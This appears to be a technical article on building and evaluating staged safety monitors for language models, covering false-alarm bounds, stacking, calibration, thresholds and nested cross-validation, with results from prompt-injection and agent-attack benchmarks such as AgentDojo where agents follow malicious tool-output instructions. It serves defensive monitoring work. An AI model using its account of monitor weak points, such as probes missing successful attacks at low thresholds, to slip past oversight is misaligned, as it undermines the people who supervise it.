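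One false alarm in 3,000 cases raises the limit to about 0.16%, and three raise it to 0.26%. These limits assume that the developer set the threshold beforehand on other data.

In the example, 1,000 of the 2,000 test prompts are harmless. Even if the monitor flagged none of them, this would only show that its false positive rate is below 0.3%. Reserving 2,000 more labelled harmless prompts for testing would be a poor use of them. The developer can instead run the monitor on several thousand ordinary user prompts that no stage has used and have people read only the ones it flags, which would be a handful at a rate near 0.1%.

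Small public test sets don't help much here. The test portion of deepset, a dataset of prompt injections used in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, has 56 legitimate prompts. A classifier with no false alarms on it could still have a false-positive rate of 5%.

Related cases also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Baygin and colleagues point out that 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people are only 30 independent cases if the aim is to predict results for new people. Similarly, suppose 300 users each contribute ten harmless prompts. If the monitor tends to flag either all of a user's prompts or none, the test has in effect 300 cases, and finding no false alarms would only show that the false alarm rate is below 1%. With a milder correlation of 0.2 between prompts from the same user, the standard correction divides 3,000 by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, which leaves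 about 1,070 effective cases and a limit of about 0.28%.

Testing on the same harmless prompts repeatedly adds no new cases either. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) held out each of four attack families in turn from both training and validation. Its detector caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average, with no false positives. Each of the four tests had about 1,000 harmless prompts, enough to put an upper bound of about 0.3% on the false-positive rate. Pooling the tests would lower that bound to below 0.1%, but only if each had used different harmless prompts.

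## Training the combiner and setting the threshold

A combiner trained on scores that the first stage gave its own training examples will give those scores too much weight, even if a separate test set makes the final score fair. Statisticians met this problem decades ago when combining models, and their solution, stacking, also works for monitors. Calibration and thresholds need the same care because developers fit them to the first stage's scores too.

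### Stacking

Stacking means training a second-stage model on the predictions of first-stage models. *Stacked Generalization* (Wolpert, 1992) introduced the method and called the two stages "level 0" and "level 1". The second stage trains only on out-of-fold predictions, meaning that each prediction comes from a model that did not train on the example it predicts.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled prompts and wants to combine a fine-tuned classifier's score with the score of a keyword filter that nobody fitted to those labels. She would proceed as follows:

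1. Put related prompts in groups, and divide the groups into five folds with about the same share of harmful prompts in each.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the base model on four folds and record its scores for the fifth. Do this five times, so that each prompt gets one out-of-fold score.
3. Train the combiner on the 1,000 out-of-fold scores, the keyword scores and the labels.
4. Fine-tune the base model once more, on all 1,000 prompts.
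5. Deploy the model from step 4 with the combiner from step 3.

This takes six rounds of fine-tuning. In step 2, the choice of when to stop training each copy also can't depend on the labels of its held-out fold, because stopping when accuracy on that fold peaks would let those labels influence the scores.

The final refit in step 4 lets the deployed model learn from all the labels, but it creates a small mismatch. The combiner learned from copies trained on about 800 prompts but receives scores from a model trained on 1,000. That model is usually a little more accurate, so the combiner gives it slightly too little weight. Using ten folds reduces the mismatch but takes eleven rounds of fine-tuning. Wolpert left out one example at a time, which nearly removes the mismatch, and recommended leaving out larger portions of the data when training is slow.

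One can also keep the copies instead of refitting. Chen, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *A Robust Stacking Framework for Training Deep Graph Models*, average the predictions of all the copies for each new case. They also repeat the split into folds several times, so that the training predictions are averages too. For a monitor meant to use little compute, this would defeat the purpose, because it would mean running five or more fine-tuned models on every prompt.

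Wolpert described the choice of models and combiner inputs as a "black art". Ting and Witten (1999), in *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, tested some of these choices on ten classification datasets. They combined a decision tree, a naive Bayes classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier, and compared the combination with the single model that did best in cross-validation. A linear combiner that received each model's class probabilities had a lower error rate than that model on nine datasets and the same rate on the tenth. The gains were statistically significant on the four largest datasets, each with more than 3,000 examples. On the largest, which had 20,000 examples, the error rate was 25.0% for the best single model, 23.2% for a linear combiner that received only the predicted classes, and 20.7% for one that received probabilities.

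A monitor's first stage should pass its score to the combiner, not just its verdict. The combiner should also be simple. When Ting and Witten used a decision tree to combine the models' probabilities, it did worse than the best single model on seven of ten datasets.

### What a combiner learns from seen scores

Breiman turned Wolpert's idea into a practical method for regression in 1996. Chen, Klusowski and Tan (2023), in *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions*, explain why he needed cross-validation to set the weights. Suppose the first-stage models are least-squares regressions, each using all the inputs of the previous one plus some more. The largest model has the lowest error on the training data, even if its additional inputs are noise. Choosing weights to minimize training error therefore puts all the weight on the largest model.

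The coin-flip example shows how much this can reduce accuracy. Its first stage regresses 1,000 random labels on 200 random inputs, and the fitted value is a worthless feature. Suppose the developer also has a useful score from a source that never used these labels. The score has a correlation of 0.30 with the label and an AUROC of about 0.67 when used alone. She trains a linear combiner on both features, using the same 1,000 examples that trained the first stage.

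On seen examples, the worthless feature's covariance with the label is 0.2 and its variance is also 0.2, so its correlation with the label is 0.2/√0.2 = 0.447. The label is the only thing that connects the two features, so their correlation with each other is 0.447 × 0.30 = 0.134. After rescaling both features to a standard deviation of 1, least squares gives these weights:

worthless feature: (0.447 − 0.134 × 0.30) / (1 − 0.134²) = 0.41

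useful score: (0.30 − 0.134 × 0.447) / (1 − 0.134²) = 0.24

The correlation between the combined score and the label on these examples is √(0.41 × 0.447 + 0.24 × 0.30), or about 0.51.

On new examples only the useful score carries any information, so the combined score's covariance with the label is 0.24 × 0.30 = 0.073. The worthless feature still adds noise, and more of it than before. Leaving an example out of a least-squares fit changes its prediction to

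(fitted value − h × label) / (1 − h),

where h is the leverage, here 0.2. The numerator has a variance of h(1 − h), so the prediction has a variance of h/(1 − h) = 0.25. New examples are in the same position as left-out ones. The worthless feature's variance therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.25, or from 1 to 1.25 on the rescaled feature. The combined score then has a variance of 0.41² × 1.25 + 0.24², or about 0.27, and its correlation with the label is 0.073/√0.27 = 0.14.

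| | Correlation with the label | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Combiner, on the examples it trained on | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Combiner, on new examples | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| Useful score alone, on new examples | 0.30 | 0.67 |

The developer would have done better to throw the first stage away.

With out-of-fold scores, the worthless feature has no systematic relationship with the label, so its weight is usually within 0.1 of zero. The combiner's correlation with the label on new examples is at least 0.28. Breiman also required the weights to be zero or positive, which removes any negative weight that arises by chance. Ting and Witten found that this rule did not affect classification accuracy but made the weights easier to interpret.

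The final refit causes a mismatch here too. With five folds, each copy trains on 800 examples, so h is 0.25 and the out-of-fold scores have a standard deviation of 0.58. The final model's scores on new examples have a standard deviation of 0.50. This difference hardly affects a combiner that gives the feature almost no weight, but it does affect a threshold.

A combiner can make the same mistake when the first stage is useful. The earlier reward model is correct on 95% of its training examples but only 80% of new ones. Suppose the keyword filter is correct on 85% of both. A combiner trained on seen examples follows the reward model when the two disagree, so its accuracy on new examples is 80%. If it were trained on out-of-fold verdicts, it would follow the filter and be correct 85% of the time.

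Chen, Klusowski and Tan avoid cross-validation by setting the weights on the training data and penalising each model for its degrees of freedom, a measure of how strongly its fitted values follow the labels. For least squares, this equals the number of input variables, which is 200 in the coin-flip example. Training error should then understate the error on fresh labels for the same inputs by 2 × 200/1,000 = 0.4, which matches the actual errors of 0.8 and 1.2. Chen and colleagues prove that, for suitably spaced models of increasing size, the combination has a lower expected error than the single model that a standard criterion picks as best. Their proof assumes that the noise level is known and that the input variables in each model were chosen without looking at the labels. Nobody has a comparable count for a fine-tuned language model, so out-of-fold scores are the practical choice.

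### The same fault inside CatBoost

A single algorithm can reuse the same labels at many stages. Gradient boosting builds a model as a sum of small decision trees, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues (2017), in *CatBoost*, point out that these errors are computed on examples whose labels the earlier trees have already used. The current model's predictions for its training examples therefore follow a different distribution from its predictions for new examples with the same inputs. They call this difference prediction shift.

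They prove that it biases the result in a case with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1 with equal chance. The true value is c₁x₁ + c₂x₂. The first tree splits on x₁ and the second on x₂. If each tree gets its own sample of n examples, the average prediction is correct, apart from a term that shrinks exponentially with n. If both use the same sample, the average prediction is off by

−c₂(x₂ − ½) / (n − 1).

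The model underestimates the effect of x₂ by a fraction 1/(n − 1), or 1% with 101 examples. The first tree cannot split on x₂, but each of its averages includes the example's own value, so it absorbs a little of the effect that the second tree should learn. The bias is small because these trees fit so few values.

It can be much larger when the algorithm replaces a category, such as a user ID, with the average label of the examples in that category. CatBoost's formula pulls this average towards a prior guess p, which counts as much as a further examples:

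(sum of the category's labels + a × p) / (number of examples in the category + a).

Suppose every user appears only once, labels are 0 or 1 at random, a is 1 and p is 0.5. A training example labelled 1 gets the value 0.75, and one labelled 0 gets 0.25. One split at 0.5 then classifies all the training examples correctly. New users have no past labels and all get 0.5, so the model is right about them half the time.

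Leaving each example out of its own average does not fully solve this. Suppose all 1,000 examples belong to one category and 500 are positive. Without a prior, leaving out a positive gives an average of 499/999, and leaving out a negative gives 500/999. A decision tree can use this difference to recover every label. Stacking can have the same weakness if it leaves out one example at a time and the combiner is flexible. Folds with equal shares of harmful prompts avoid this problem, because the remaining data then have the same share whichever fold is left out.

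CatBoost puts the training examples in random order and computes each example's average from earlier examples only. When building trees, it also computes each example's error using a model trained only on earlier examples. Keeping a separate model for every position would be too slow, so CatBoost keeps models only at positions that double each time. On one large dataset, training this way took about 1.7 times as long as ordinary boosting.

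Prokhorenkova and colleagues compared four ways of computing the category averages on eight datasets. The table shows how much higher the log loss, which penalises confident wrong probabilities, was than with ordered averages:

| Labels used for an example's category average | Median increase | Range |
|---|---|---|
| All, including its own | 23% | 1.1% to 57% |
| All except its own | 4.2% | 1.6% to 27% |
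| Those of a separate portion of the data | 1.6% | 0.9% to 8.3% |

Using a separate portion worked best of the three on most datasets. It removed most of the damage from the leak, even though each step had less data. Ordering mattered much less for the trees themselves. Without it, log loss was 3.9% higher on one dataset and 1.1% higher on another, and it changed by 0.6% or less in either direction on the other seven. The two datasets where ordering clearly helped each had fewer than 40,000 training examples, which fits the theorem's prediction that the bias shrinks as the data grow.

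Developers who fine-tune a language model in a single pass could use CatBoost's ordering idea by recording the model's score for each prompt just before the training step that uses that prompt's label. This gives scores for unseen examples without extra fine-tuning. The early scores would come from a barely trained model, so the combiner should probably ignore them. CatBoost has a similar problem with early examples, so it uses several orders and disregards some early examples when choosing splits. Prokhorenkova and colleagues tested ordering only with decision trees, so using it here remains a suggestion.

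### Why activations are harder to pool than scores

Out-of-fold scores from five fine-tuned copies can go into one training set because every copy's score estimates the chance that a prompt is harmful. Activation vectors aren't comparable in this way, because nothing in training forces the 1,000th number in a layer to represent the same feature in every copy.

Suppose each activation is a single number. In half the copies, harmful prompts are near +1 and harmless ones near −1, while in the other half the signs are reversed. A probe trained on any one copy would separate that copy's prompts perfectly, but a linear probe trained on the pooled activations would have a weight of zero. Even if the five copies agreed with each other, the deployed model would be a sixth, trained separately on all the data, and it might not agree with them.

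The five copies start from the same base model and share most of their training data, so they probably differ much less than this. As noted earlier, probes trained on a base model still ranked prompts well on later versions of it, but changes in the activations affect a threshold more than a ranking. A developer who wants to pool activations should first train a probe on one copy and test it on another, using prompts that neither copy trained on.

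One remedy is to express the activations in shared coordinates. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, choose a fixed set of prompts, called anchors, and run them through every model. They describe a new example by the angles between its activations and those of each anchor. With 600 anchors, every model produces 600 numbers per example, and the 50th always refers to the same anchor. A probe trained on one model can then take another model's numbers as input without new labels.

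They tested this on six language models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. In the safety task, probes predicted whether Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, would label a model's response as unsafe. Each cell gives the average AUROC:

| Prompts | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
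| Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |

For the last column, they chose the source probe by how well it worked on the other models, without using labels from the target model. Changing the coordinates lowered performance by one to two points, and moving to another model lowered it by a further four to nine. Some transfers had larger drops. On TruthfulQA with two answer choices, the AUROC for predicting the correct answer fell from 0.891 to about 0.73, although the information was still easy to read in each model.

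Transfer between five copies of one model should be easier than transfer between these different products, but Bakker and Louizos did not test that. In their safety task, they used the 600 training prompts as anchors. In a staged monitor with five folds, four of the five copies would have trained on any given labelled prompt and the fifth would not, so unlabelled prompts that no copy trained on would be safer anchors.

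A developer who does not want to align activations can pass only scores to the second stage, keep separate data for the probe, or probe the base model. Scores are the natural choice for a combiner, and recent evidence on safety monitors supports using them. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, combined a text classifier with an activation probe and trained the combiner on out-of-fold scores, keeping related examples in the same fold. With each threshold set on separate data for a false-positive rate of at most 5%, the text classifier caught 38% of high-stakes inputs, the probe 50% and the combination 64%. In another test, on attacks against AI agents, the combination did no better than the probe alone. A second stage that receives only scores also loses anything else the activations contain.

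Probing the base model remains the sensible starting point. If the second stage has to read a fine-tuned model's activations, the simplest solution is to reserve a separate portion of the labelled data for it, which requires only one round of fine-tuning. The CatBoost comparison suggests that dividing the data usually does much less harm than a serious leak, although the comparison involved decision trees and much larger datasets than most safety teams have. Alignment is the least attractive of the four options for now, because it requires several rounds of fine-tuning and could lose more accuracy than it gains from using all the labels.

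### Turning scores into probabilities

Some monitors convert their score into a probability of harm. A common method, proposed by John Platt for an older kind of classifier called a support vector machine, is to fit an S-shaped curve. Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, write the curve as

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(A × score + B)),

where A and B are numbers fitted to labelled examples. With only two numbers to fit, the calibration step seems too simple to overfit, and when Roth fitted calibrators on all the data, including the test set, it had little effect. But the curve can be badly wrong if the scores themselves come from seen examples.

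In the coin-flip example, the fitted values of seen positives centre on +0.2 and those of seen negatives on −0.2, both with a variance of 0.16. The best-fitting curve has A = −0.4/0.16 = −2.5 and B = 0. This curve would assign a new example with a score of 1 a 92% probability of being positive, when the true probability is 50%.

Platt recognised the problem in support vector machines, where training pushes the scores of many training examples to exactly +1 or −1. He suggested holding out some of the data, for instance 30%, and fitting the curve to the machine's scores on it. For scarce data, he suggested using three-fold cross-validation and fitting the curve to the pooled out-of-fold scores.

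His method also replaces the labels 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme targets. With 100 positive and 900 negative examples, the targets are 101/102, or about 0.990, and 1/902, or about 0.001. This helps when there are few examples, but it does not correct a leak. The coin-flip example has 500 positives, so its upper target is 0.998 and the curve barely changes.

Standard software follows the same principle but can't enforce it for a whole monitor. *Probability calibration*, part of scikit-learn's documentation, advises calibrating on data that were not used to fit the model. The library's CalibratedClassifierCV tool can do this by cross-validation. But if a developer gives the tool a probe and stored activations, it refits only the probe. The fine-tuned model that produced the activations was still trained on every label, so the calibration scores are not truly out-of-fold.

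### Setting the threshold

The threshold is also fitted in the second stage. Developers often choose it from the scores of harmless examples, for instance as the score that only 1% of them exceed. If they also trained the first stage on those examples, labeled "harmless", training has pushed the examples' scores down, and the threshold will be too low for new harmless prompts.

In the coin-flip example, treat the negatives as harmless. Seen negatives have an average score of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. If their scores follow a normal curve, 1% of them exceed a threshold of −0.2 + 2.33 × 0.4 = 0.73. New negatives have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the same threshold is only 1.46 standard deviations above their average, and about 7.2% of them exceed it.

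The relative error grows as the target becomes stricter. The table assumes that the monitor scores each conversation once:

| Target false-positive rate | Intended alarms per million harmless conversations | Actual alarms | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 72,000 | 7.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 19,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 5,000 | 0.5% |

With 500 seen negatives, the developer could read a 1% threshold directly from the scores but would have to estimate the other two thresholds from the normal curve. If reviewers can check 1,000 conversations per million, then at the rate in the second row, they would receive 19 times that many. Increasing the first stage from 200 inputs to 500 makes the problem worse, and a threshold set for 1% would then flag 25% of new negatives.

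Out-of-fold scores remove most of this error but make the threshold too high. With five folds, their standard deviation is 0.58, so a 1% threshold would be at 1.34. Only 0.36% of new negatives would score above that under the final model. With ten folds the rate is 0.64%. The monitor would raise fewer false alarms than its operator can tolerate, and a monitor with real predictive power would miss attacks that a lower threshold would catch.

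It is better to set the threshold after both stages are finished, on harmless examples that neither stage has used. These need not come from the labelled set. As noted earlier, Anthropic set a threshold using a public set of chats, and an operator can use a sample of ordinary traffic if harmful requests in it are rare. If the developer retrains either stage, she has to set the threshold again. A combiner's weight also should not be chosen on the test exchanges, although Constitutional Classifiers++ chose it that way.

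### From thresholds to alarm policies

A fair threshold still requires enough harmless examples. Gao aims to keep the false-positive rate at or below a target with 95% confidence. If the threshold is the highest score among independent harmless examples, the arithmetic is the same as for a test with no false alarms, so Gao needs 59 examples for a 5% target, 299 for 1% and about 3,000 for 0.1%. With more examples, the operator can lower the threshold and catch more attacks. For instance, with 372 harmless examples and a 5% target, Gao could use the 12th-highest score.

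Gao's procedure sets no threshold when there are too few examples. This happened in a test on software agents that operate a web application, which had only 23 independent harmless cases. The monitor raised no alarms, so its false-positive rate was zero, but Gao does not count this as a success because a monitor that never raises an alarm also detects nothing.

Operators also have to decide whether to count each turn or each conversation as one case. A monitor that checks every turn has many chances to raise a false alarm in the same conversation. If each check has a 5% false-positive rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, in ten checks and 64% in 20. In the coin-flip example, ten independent checks at the leaky 1% threshold would flag about 530,000 of every million harmless conversations, and even a correct 1% threshold would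 flag about 96,000. Checks on a real conversation are usually related, which lowers these figures, so the best approach is to set the threshold using the highest score from each harmless conversation.

A threshold set on fresh data can still miss its target false-alarm rate if the prompts change. Gao tested probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents meet malicious instructions hidden in the output of their tools. Each case consisted of up to ten attempts at the same task, and counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged at least one attempt in which the agent did not carry out the attack. Gao set the threshold for a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, using 100 cases separate from the training and test data. On 75 test cases, the rate was 18.7% for the main activation probe and 20.0% for the combined monitor. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution,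 the chance of a rate at least as high as the probe's would have been about 0.2%. Test labels had not leaked into the threshold, so the higher rates were probably due to differences between the test and calibration tasks.

At Gao's target rate of 10%, a million such cases would produce 100,000 false alarms. At the measured rates, they would produce 187,000 to 200,000. This error is smaller than the one in the coin-flip example at 1%, but fresh data alone could not prevent it. Operators should count false alarms during the first days of use and use that traffic to adjust the threshold.

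The average can also hide large differences between groups. With the 5% threshold, a text-based monitor raised false alarms in 2.7% of AgentDojo cases overall but in 14.3% of those involving Slack, a workplace messaging service. These percentages reflect only two false alarms, both in Slack cases. Every attack that the monitors caught at that setting also came from Slack cases.

A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that a monitor will be useful at a threshold with an acceptable false-positive rate. On AgentDojo, a probe that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92 for individual attempts, yet at the 5% threshold it detected none of the 38 cases with a successful attack. Gao tried training the probe specifically for low false-positive rates, in a task of predicting whether a model would refuse a request. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, while detection at the 10%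 threshold rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. However, Gao had already seen the test results when trying this, and a version aimed at 5% cut detection from 72% to 57%, so the method is not yet reliable. A developer choosing between monitors should compare how many attacks each one catches at the false-positive rate the operator can tolerate, using thresholds set on data that neither stage has used.

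## Estimating the accuracy of the whole pipeline

After training both stages and setting the threshold, a developer needs to know how well the monitor will work on new prompts. Cross-validation gives a fair estimate only if she repeats every step that used labels for each split, using only that split's training portion. In a staged monitor, those steps can include fine-tuning, choosing the layer, training the probe and combiner, and setting the threshold. Varma and Simon (2006) explain in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* that cross-validation measures a procedure for turning a set of examples into a classifier. Every step that shapes the classifier is part of that procedure, so doing one of them only once, on all the data, makes the estimate unreliable.

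Steps that learn from the examples but not their labels, such as rescaling the activations, should also be fit on each training portion separately. These steps usually matter much less, as Roth found, but in a teaching example that Baygin and colleagues constructed, rescaling on all the data raises the accuracy from 82.5% to 88.3%. Only steps that do not depend on the data can stay outside the loop. A developer can therefore reuse activations from a frozen base model that never learned from these labels, but has to relearn a fine-tuned representation on each training portion.

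### Nested cross-validation

Researchers can use cross-validation to choose between versions of a model or to measure how good a model is. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, the statistician Stone was the first to clearly distinguish the two uses. Nested cross-validation does both, using an inner loop for choosing and an outer loop for measuring.

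Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled prompts and a model with 32 layers. She plans to fine-tune the model, train a probe on the same prompts, and pick the best layer for it. She would proceed as follows:

1. Put related prompts in groups, and divide the groups into five outer folds of about 200 prompts.
2. Set one outer fold aside, and divide the other 800 prompts into four inner folds, again keeping groups whole.
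3. For each inner fold, fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the other 600 prompts. Train a probe on each of its 32 layers with the same 600, and score the 200 prompts in the inner fold.
4. Choose the layer with the highest average AUROC over the four inner folds.
5. Fine-tune another fresh copy on all 800 prompts, train one probe at the chosen layer, and score the outer fold once.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other four outer folds, and average the five AUROCs.

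She averages the AUROCs because the five models may score prompts on slightly different scales, which would distort an AUROC computed from the pooled scores. If she also wants a false-positive rate, she has to set the threshold in step 5, using harmless prompts from outside the outer fold.

The selected layer may differ across the five outer folds. This does not invalidate the estimate, because layer selection is part of the procedure being tested. Wide variation suggests that the layers are about equally good, or that 800 prompts are too few to tell them apart.

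Each outer fold takes four fine-tuning runs in the inner loop and one in step 5, so the whole procedure takes 5 × (4 + 1) = 25 fine-tuning runs. It also takes 5 × (4 × 32 + 1) = 645 probe fits. One fine-tuned copy supplies the activations for all 32 layers, so comparing fewer layers would save only probe fits, which take little computation. Comparing three learning rates for the fine-tuning would increase the number of fine-tuning runs from 25 to 5 × (4 × 3 + 1) = 65.

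The developer builds a model for deployment, separate from these 25, by applying the same procedure to all 1,000 prompts, which takes five more runs. She could instead use a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the layer selected most often across the outer folds, and fine-tune only once more.

A single clean split needs only one fine-tuning run. The developer fine-tunes on 600 prompts, trains 32 probes on the same 600, chooses the layer on 200 validation prompts, and tests the chosen probe on the remaining 200. If a run takes six hours on one machine, the single split takes six hours and the nested version takes about six days.

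The extra computation makes the estimate more precise, because testing on all 1,000 prompts instead of 200 cuts the standard error by about half. To match that with a single split, the developer would need 800 more labelled test prompts, so she should compare the cost of those labels with that of 24 more runs. The runs are probably cheaper for a small classifier such as BERT, but for a large language model the labels are usually cheaper, unless an expert in weapons or cyberattacks has to spend a long time on each one.

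Nested cross-validation is most useful when data are scarce and many settings must be chosen. *RobustModelMaker* (Barnard, 2026) cites work by Vabalas and colleagues on small-sample classification. In that work, the bias of ordinary cross-validation grew with the number of settings tried and was worst with sample sizes in the low hundreds. Nesting removed the bias but made the estimates more variable.

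### How large the error can be

Baygin and colleagues illustrate the worst case with 60 examples, 10,000 features of pure noise and random labels. In the faulty version, an analyst ranks the features on all 60 labels, keeps the best ones and then cross-validates a classifier on them, which gives an accuracy of 93.3%. When the analyst instead selects the features again inside each training portion, the accuracy is 51.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Baygin and colleagues constructed these figures for teaching rather than measuring them in an experiment.

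A rough calculation suggests that 93.3% is realistic. Among 10,000 noise features, the ten most correlated with 60 random labels will have correlations of about 0.45. Each of the ten then separates the two classes by about one standard deviation. Summing ten independent features of that strength classifies about 94% of the 60 examples correctly, although the features can't predict the labels of new examples. A developer who uses all her labels to pick neurons for a probe risks the same inflated accuracy.

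Varma and Simon simulated the less obvious mistake of reporting the lowest cross-validation error found during tuning as the classifier's true error. They generated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 40 samples in two equal classes and 6,000 features that did not differ between the classes. For each dataset, they tuned a classifier by cross-validation and recorded the lowest error. They then measured the tuned classifier's true error on independent data and found it was no better than chance.

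Varma and Simon tried two kinds of classifier. They tuned one setting for shrunken centroids, which assign a sample to the class with the nearer average, and the reported error was below 30% in 18.5% of datasets. They tuned two settings for a support vector machine, and the reported error was below 30% in 38% of datasets. Forty independent coin flips would give an error below 30% only about 0.3% of the time, although cross-validated errors vary somewhat more because they are not independent. The support vector machine used only three features, which they selected afresh in every fold. The only mistake was reporting the score that had guided the tuning. Nested cross-validation gave estimates very close to the true error on these data and on data with ten informative features.

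Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, measured the effect on 13 standard benchmarks with real signal in most of them. They tuned two settings of a kernel classifier, either once on all the data or separately inside each of ten folds, and repeated this on up to 100 random samples of each benchmark. Four of the results show the range:

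| Benchmark | Error, tuned once on all data | Error, tuned inside each fold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 26.28% | 27.47% | 1.19 points |
| Thyroid | 3.74% | 4.28% | 0.54 points |
| Heart | 16.34% | 16.57% | 0.24 points |
| Twonorm (artificial data) | 2.48% | 2.50% | 0.02 points |

Tuning on all the data made the error look lower on all 13 benchmarks, and the difference was statistically significant on 11. Most of the differences are small, but they are often as large as the gaps between competing methods. On the thyroid data, tuning this way understated the error by an eighth.

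Cawley and Talbot also examined a common compromise, in which researchers tune on the first five samples of a benchmark and use the median settings for all 100. On the heart data this lowered the error by 1.01 points. Part of the gain comes from reusing test examples, but the bias persisted on artificial data where no test example had influenced the settings. The median of five tuning runs is steadier than a single run, so the compromise tests a better procedure than someone with only one dataset can use. The compromise also helped one of three classifiers more than the others. That classifier looked significantly better than the other two when the compromise was used for it alone, but not when it was used for all three. A biased test may therefore rank classifiers incorrectly as well as give them the wrong scores.

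Too much tuning can also make the model itself worse. Cawley and Talbot generated 1,000 small datasets of 64 examples and tuned a classifier on each, step by step, to reduce its cross-validated error. That error kept falling, but the average error on new data began to rise after 30 to 40 steps. An automated search over probe designs could make probes worse in the same way.

### Choosing a layer, a seed or a weight on the test set

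Suppose the probes on all 32 layers have a true AUROC of 0.80, and each measured AUROC has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, which is typical of a test with about 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. The largest of 32 such errors is on average 2.07 standard deviations above zero, so the highest measured AUROC should be about 0.80 + 2.07 × 0.02 = 0.84. A developer who reports this figure would overstate the probe's AUROC by about 0.04.

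In practice the errors are correlated, because neighbouring layers carry similar information and all the probes are tested on the same difficult prompts. If every pair of errors has a correlation of r, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − r). The best layer would then score about 0.83 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.81 for a correlation of 0.9. A larger test set also reduces the excess, which halves when the number of prompts quadruples.

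The same arithmetic applies to random seeds. With 100 seeds and independent errors, the best score would be about 2.5 standard deviations too high. Trying 100 seeds on each of 32 layers gives 3,200 versions, but the excess rises only to about 3.5 standard deviations. Trying different combiner weights usually inflates the best score less, because a monitor scores almost the same with a weight of 0.50 as with 0.55. Baygin and colleagues calculate that if 50 whole pipelines are each 86% accurate and their errors are independent, the best score on a shared test of 200 cases will average 91.2%.

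Usually some layers really are better than others. Suppose the true AUROCs also vary around 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the same as the measurement error. The best measured AUROC is then about 0.86, and the true AUROC of that layer is about 0.83, so half of its apparent advantage over the average layer is real. The search was worth doing, but the developer needs other prompts to measure the gain. If she chooses the layer on validation prompts, she should report that layer's test score, not its validation score or the best test score among the layers.

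### A probe that was not fully nested

PRISM, a recent safety probe, illustrates how to interpret a score when the choice of layer was not nested. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*, built it to flag instructions that would be dangerous for a household robot to carry out, such as microwaving an egg. They used frozen language models, so the models were not fine-tuned on the labels. Their most careful test uses 10,000 instructions built from 650 object-place combinations.

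Wang and colleagues first compared the 36 layers of Qwen2.5-3B by cross-validation with the instructions split at random. Layer 25 had the highest AUROC, 0.905. A control probe reached 0.735 on labels they had reassigned among the combinations so that physics no longer explained them, so much of the score could come from recognising combinations. When they kept each combination in a single fold, the AUROCs at layer 25 fell to 0.718 for PRISM and 0.398 for the control. They state that this estimate is not fully nested because they did not choose the layer again inside each training portion.

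The drop from 0.905 to 0.718 is due to the grouping, since the layer stayed the same. The unnested choice of layer could have biased the 0.718 in either direction. Labels from every combination influenced the choice, which tends to raise the score. But the random split also gave higher scores to layers that help a probe recognise combinations, so another layer might do better on new ones.

The upward bias is probably small. If the 650 combinations count as independent cases, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02, and picking the best of 36 equally good layers would add at most about 0.04 to it. PRISM would still be far ahead of the control without that gain. Because the model is frozen, fully nested cross-validation with five outer and four inner folds would have taken 5 × (4 × 36 + 1) = 725 probe fits and no fine-tuning.

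The choice of layer matters more for one of their closer comparisons. On a benchmark of 600 household tasks, they chose the layer that gave the highest cross-validated accuracy for logistic regression, the type of classifier PRISM uses. They then compared PRISM with other classifiers on activations from that layer. With the largest model, PRISM was 87.7% accurate and a support vector machine was 86.0% accurate, a difference of about ten tasks. Choosing the layer to suit PRISM could account for some or all of that difference.

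### The average monitor and the deployed monitor

Even a correct nested estimate measures only how well the developer's procedure works on average. It averages the accuracy of five monitors, each trained on 800 prompts, that she will discard. The monitor she deploys may be better or worse than that average.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, show that cross-validation reveals little about the difference. For least-squares regression with normally distributed noise, they prove that the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error, given the inputs. If two teams had the same inputs but labels drawn separately from the same source, the second team's cross-validation would estimate the error of the first team's model just as well as the first team's own. In simulations of logistic regression, the estimate tracked the fitted model's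 error only weakly. *Estimating misclassification error* advises against using cross-validation for this purpose.

Nobody has proved such a result for fine-tuned language models, but individual monitors can clearly differ from the average. Kramár and colleagues saw this in the probes they trained from 100 random seeds. Some of that spread is measurement noise, but they could not have learned from an average over seeds which probe they had.

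A test on reserved prompts measures the frozen monitor. Bates and colleagues point out that the estimate is unbiased for the model tested and that its standard error is valid. If the developer then retrains on all the data, including the test prompts, the estimate no longer describes the model she deploys. The new model will probably be slightly better, but she has no reserved prompts left to test it. For a safety monitor, deploying the tested version is usually wiser, because retraining also changes the scores on which the threshold depends.

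The best design therefore depends on the question. A developer who wants to know whether a monitor is good enough to deploy should freeze it and test it on reserved prompts. For a researcher who wants to know whether fine-tuning generally improves probes, nested cross-validation is better because it averages over several training runs, whereas one lucky run could decide a single comparison.

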